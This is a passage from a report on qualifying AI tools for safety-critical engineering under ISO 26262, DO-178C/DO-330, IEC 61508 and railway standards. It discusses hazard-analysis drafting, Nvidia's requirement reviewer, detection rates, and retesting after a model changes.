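| An engineer does the analysis, then asks the AI what is missing | 90% |

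The comparison is less fair than it looks because the 88% depends on three engineers. With only one, the formula gives 84%. Removing the AI from the three-engineer arrangement lowers the result by less than 0.2 points, so the engineers account for nearly all of it.

The 90% assumes that the engineer has the full time available. If managers cut it by 40%, as in the first arrangement, the engineer's own share falls to 0.6 × 0.85 = 0.51, and the result becomes

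0.51 + 0.49 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.65 ≈ 0.67

The two remaining factors of 0.7 are the share of the AI's suggestions that the engineer accepts and the share of its ability that the AI keeps when it sees the engineer's list first. Starting without the AI is then no better than reviewing its draft. With full time in both cases, the figures are 90% and 70%. In this model, a project that changes the order of work but also shortens the schedule could lose the whole benefit.

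The model also counts only the real hazards that a team finds. It assumes that reviewers keep every correct row, and it applies no penalty for invented rows. Its percentages are therefore not forecasts, but a project could use the model to decide what to measure, such as how many hazards engineers find with and without seeing a draft first.

Stein similarly recommends that, for conclusions with serious consequences, a qualified person form a judgement before seeing the AI's output. For less important items, the extra work may not be worthwhile. Stein also recommends blind tests, in which someone inserts errors into a draft to see whether reviewers find them.

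For a hazard table, those tests should include deleted rows as well as wrong ones. In a hypothetical test with 20 of each, a reviewer might find 17 wrong ratings but only 6 deleted hazards. The combined detection rate of 58% would not show how rarely the reviewer notices omissions. Even a perfect score would not be conclusive, because a reviewer with a true detection rate of 86% would find all 20 errors of one kind about 5% of the time.

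### The ISO 26262 tool classification

Detection rates matter to certification because one factor in ISO 26262 is how likely a team is to catch a tool's errors. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) lists confidence in software tools among the standard's supporting requirements, along with change and configuration management.

The classification starts with tool impact (TI). A tool is TI1 if there is a good argument that its errors cannot introduce a fault into a safety-related product or hide one. Otherwise it is TI2. Tool error detection (TD) then describes the confidence that the team will prevent or detect wrong output: high for TD1, medium for TD2 and lower for TD3. Together they give the tool confidence level (TCL):

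| | TD1 | TD2 | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI1 | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| TI2 | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

A higher tool confidence level (TCL) means that the tool needs more evidence, despite the name. A tool at TCL1 needs no qualification. For the other levels, the standard lists four qualification methods: experience from earlier use, assessment of the supplier's development process, validation of the tool, and development of the tool to a safety standard. It highly recommends the last two for products at ASIL D.

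A model that drafts a hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA) has tool impact TI2. If it rates the controllability of a dangerous event C0 instead of C3, the event becomes QM and nobody writes a safety goal for it. Requiring an engineer to approve every row does not make the model TI1, because approval is a way to detect errors and belongs under tool error detection (TD).

The detection class depends on the review. A cautious team might classify three versions of the same work like this:

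| Review | Wrong rating | Missing hazard | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No independent check | TD3 | TD3 | TCL3 |
| An engineer checks the finished table | TD2 | TD3 | TCL3 |
| Another team completes its own HARA before seeing the draft, then compares the two | TD1 | TD1 | TCL1 |

These are judgements, not values from the standard, and another team could defend different ones. The missing hazard determines the result in the second row, because good detection of wrong ratings does not help with a hazard that was never listed. The result in the third row also depends on having a competent second team. If both teams use the same model or the same incomplete system description, they may miss the same hazard.

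ISO 26262 already requires an independent review of the HARA. But a reviewer can be independent of the team that wrote a draft and still let the draft determine what they look for, in which case the review may not justify TD1.

In the third version, people still have to do a full HARA, so the model saves little work and mainly provides a second opinion. As a compromise that takes less work, engineers could list the hazards and driving situations independently, then let the model draft descriptions and propose ratings. The team would still have to justify how it detects wrong ratings, but the model would no longer determine which hazards appear.

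### Nvidia's requirement reviewer

Nvidia has engineers write the software requirements for DriveOS, its operating system for vehicles, and uses AI to check them. *Applying AI to safety-critical product development* (Di Miscio and Saracino, 2026), written by two Nvidia engineers, describes the tool. The tool checks whether requirements are correct, complete, consistent and properly broken down. It reports possible defects but cannot edit the requirements, and a person decides what to do.

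Di Miscio and Saracino argue that people cannot do all of this checking alone. Comparing thousands of documents with one another produces tens of millions of pairs, which they estimate would take tens of thousands of engineering days to review manually.

The slides divide the tool into eight processing phases and examine how an error in each could spread. Five phases are ordinary deterministic software, two are mixed, and one relies mainly on the language model. The slides classify the tool as TI2, because a missed defect could remain in a requirement, and TD1, because of checks in the tool, the workflow and later development. The expected tool confidence level is therefore TCL1. The slides do not report an outside assessor's decision or any measured detection rates.

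Nvidia allows engineers to use the findings to support the case that the requirements are good, but not as the only evidence. The slides also name automation bias and complacency as risks, and recommend accepting more false alarms from the tool to miss fewer defects.

An invented example shows what this trade-off involves. Suppose 50 of 1,000 requirements have a defect. The tool flags 45 of them and also flags 95 sound requirements, so 68% of its 140 alarms are false. Engineers alone would find 80% of the defects. If they judge every flagged requirement correctly, the number of missed defects depends on how they treat the rest:

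| Way of working | Defects missed |
|---|---|
| Engineers read everything without the tool | 10 |
| Engineers read only the flagged requirements | 5 |
| Engineers read everything, but find only 20% of the defects in unflagged requirements | 4 |
| Engineers read everything as carefully as before, and their misses are independent of the tool's | 1 |

Here the tool helps even if the engineers become careless and read only the requirements it flags, because it finds 90% of the defects. If it found only 60%, they would miss 20 defects, twice as many as without the tool. A project needs to know the tool's detection rate and how the tool affects the reviewers before claiming TD1.

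Nvidia plans to let AI generate requirements only after the review tools have proved reliable, and then to check the generated requirements with those tools. This adds a layer of review, but a generator and a reviewer based on similar models may make the same errors.

### Aviation, industrial plants and railways

In aviation, DO-178C covers software and DO-330 covers the qualification of tools. A tool needs qualification if it replaces, reduces or automates a required process and nobody verifies its output. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of a program that checks software mathematically, lists some of DO-330's requirements: a document that defines what the tool should do, a plan for verifying it, a process for handling faults, and controls to ensure that developers use the qualified version. Each release that changes the tool's abilities may need qualification again. Repeating the process is a burden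 for any program that changes often, and is harder for a language model because nobody can fully specify its behaviour.

In a paper for a 2026 meeting of the UN's civil aviation body, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) applies a similar principle to AI tools. It says that a tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output, but that an organisation that relies on the output in safety-related work without that check should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk.

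In *AI-Based Tooling*, a presentation from the software company Wind River, Charrier (2026) doubts that AI tools suit current qualification methods, because the tools' results are probabilistic. Charrier concludes that a human must stay involved until the qualification standard changes.

IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, sorts software tools into three classes. A T1 tool produces nothing that can contribute to the product's code. A T2 tool supports testing or verification, so its errors can hide a defect but not create one. A T3 tool's output can contribute directly or indirectly to the code. The 2010 edition gives a requirements tool that does not generate code as an example of T1. That classification makes sense when people write the requirements themselves. A language model that writes them can introduce an error that programmers then implement, so it fits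 the definition of T3 better than the T1 example.

A team that used a model to draft software requirements would therefore face different questions in each industry:

| Standard | Main question | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Will the team catch wrong output? | TCL1 to TCL3, depending on the review |
| DO-178C and DO-330 | Does anyone verify the output? | No qualification if people verify all of it |
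| IEC 61508, 2010 edition | Can the output affect the code? | T3 by definition, despite the T1 example |

The third edition of IEC 61508 will add requirements for such tools. Voting on the standard's software part closed on 13 November 2026, according to IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026). The 2025 draft of that part includes a mandatory annex that classifies tools by how engineers use them. The new general part adds more detailed requirements for people's competence and for the independence of safety assessors. The 61508 Association expects publication in early 2027, according to its *Standards Development*.

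ISO/IEC TS 22440 will deal more directly with AI. Part 1 covers the use of AI to design, develop and verify safety functions, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a page by the German standards body DIN. *AI-based Tooling* (2026), by ELISA, a project on Linux in safety-critical systems, describes an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools. ELISA still listed the specification as a draft in June 2026. The comment period for the committee draft of Part 3, which contains examples, had closed on 11 April, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*.

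A proposed amendment to the railway software standard EN 50716 offers guidance without adding technical requirements. The text in iTeh Standards' *Railway Applications* notes that AI can be part of a tool in any of the three classes, T1 to T3. For cloud tools with changing models, it recommends recording model and data versions and considering ways to reproduce results later, such as keeping local copies. A project can store an open model itself, but it usually can't store a commercial model that it accesses over the internet.

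EASA's wider rules for AI are also incomplete. Its first proposal covers systems that learn from data and leaves generative AI for a later extension, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* shows that the agency's programme for 2024 to 2027 includes work on trustworthy AI tools. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that EASA is examining ten AI systems, chosen from 50 submissions, and that one of the ten helps engineers with certification. Being selected does not mean the tool is approved for use on a real project.

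Stein finds that nuclear guidance from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the International Atomic Energy Agency covers people's use of automation in plants but does not fully address regulators' use of AI in their own reviews.

### When the model changes

A prompt template can be only part of the evidence for a tool, because it fixes the instructions and examples but the output also depends on the model. If the provider replaces the model, the same template may give different ratings, and the old test results no longer show how the tool performs.

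The evidence therefore applies to the combination of model version, template, examples, schema, settings, source documents and checking software that was tested. If the provider does not identify the exact model version, the project team cannot show that it is still using that combination. Repeating a few prompts helps to detect a change, but ordinary variation between runs can be mistaken for one.

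Hildebrandt recommends testing every new prompt version on known cases, including some with traps. One case might leave out the procedure that an analyst needs to judge an operator's action. A good prompt leads the model to report the gap, and a poor one leads it to fill the gap with general statements. Hildebrandt also recommends recording why someone changed the prompt and what improvement they expected, then sorting reviewers' corrections by type. The same approach can show what to test after a change:

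| Change | What to test again |
|---|---|
| New model version | All known cases, in repeated runs, and whether reviewers catch the new errors |
| New examples or rating definitions | All known cases, including those with missing facts |
| New field or allowed value | Import, links between rows, and a sample of the content |
| New system specification | Every row that depends on the changed facts |
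| New reviewers or a shorter schedule | Detection of wrong and deleted rows |

An overall score can hide new errors. Suppose the old model rates 270 of 300 known hazards correctly and its replacement rates 276 correctly. The new model may have corrected 18 of the old errors and introduced 12 new ones. Reviewers who have learned where the old model tends to fail may not look for the new errors, so someone should examine those 12 before the team accepts the change.

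A small test also cannot establish a low error rate. If a tool makes a dangerous error in 1% of cases, the chance that 299 independent cases contain none is

0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.05

A team therefore needs 299 cases without a dangerous error to show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 1%. The cases must also resemble the project's real work. Without chain-of-thought prompting, the models in the SAFARI test rated 14.9% of the ASIL A, B and C events as QM. A model with that error rate would have a 4% chance of rating 20 such events without making this mistake.

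### Qualifying the tool or the workflow

The argument for qualifying the tool is that it saves little work if people must repeat everything it does. An assessor can inspect tests run on a fixed version, and other projects can reuse the results if their tasks are similar enough. A team that wants to rely on unverified output needs evidence about the tool itself, and EASA's position reflects this.

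That evidence is difficult to produce for hazard analysis, because experts can disagree about the right answer and nobody has a complete list of hazards to test a new product against. Peter Bernard Ladkin, a specialist in safety standards, argues that code written by a language model cannot meet IEC 61508, DO-178C or ISO 26262, partly because IEC 61508 alone has more than 50 documentation requirements for code (exchange reproduced in *AI Hallucination Cases*, Ellims, 2025). His argument concerns finished code, so it does not rule out using a model to suggest hazards that engineers then analyse themselves.

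Siddique instead proposes qualifying the workflow. An assessor would ask who did the first analysis, whether the AI is good enough for the way the team uses it, and whether a person or the AI identified each hazard. Two identical FMEA tables could then deserve different levels of trust if one came from a full human analysis and the other from a quick review of an AI draft.

Siddique overstates the gap in current standards. ISO 26262 already covers how a team uses a tool and detects its errors, and the draft of IEC 61508 classifies tools by use. But neither requires a team to measure whether seeing an AI draft makes reviewers worse at noticing what the draft omits. A team can therefore claim TD1 based on human review without knowing how often its reviewers notice a missing hazard.

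Workflow qualification would not remove the need to test the model. Even Siddique's threshold requires an estimate of how many hazards the AI finds, and that estimate applies only to the version tested. The assessor also needs evidence that people follow the workflow under schedule pressure, because a procedure that calls for independent analysis offers little protection if engineers open the AI draft first.

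The right balance depends on the task. Thomas and Wagner (2026), in *Culture Clashes*, classify uses of language models by how independently the model acts, how much its errors matter, and how easily people can observe them. An engineer can compare a reformatted requirement with the approved original, but has nothing to compare when a model decides which hazards to include and may omit a serious one. Thomas and Wagner also warn against unwarranted rejection, which can do harm if an engineer dismisses a real hazard because an AI suggested it.

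For a HARA, current evidence supports an independent human analysis more than a qualified model working alone. The SAFARI results show frequent errors in the ratings, and a test on known hazards cannot show that a model will find the unknown ones in a new design. Tool tests can still justify narrower uses, such as checking names or finding inconsistent requirements. Some projects already label AI output to prevent overreliance, and Tetteh and colleagues forbid their tool to present an analysis as ready for certification. Such labels are sensible, but a claim that engineers would have caught the errors in a draft needs a record of what they checked and what they looked for beyond the draft.
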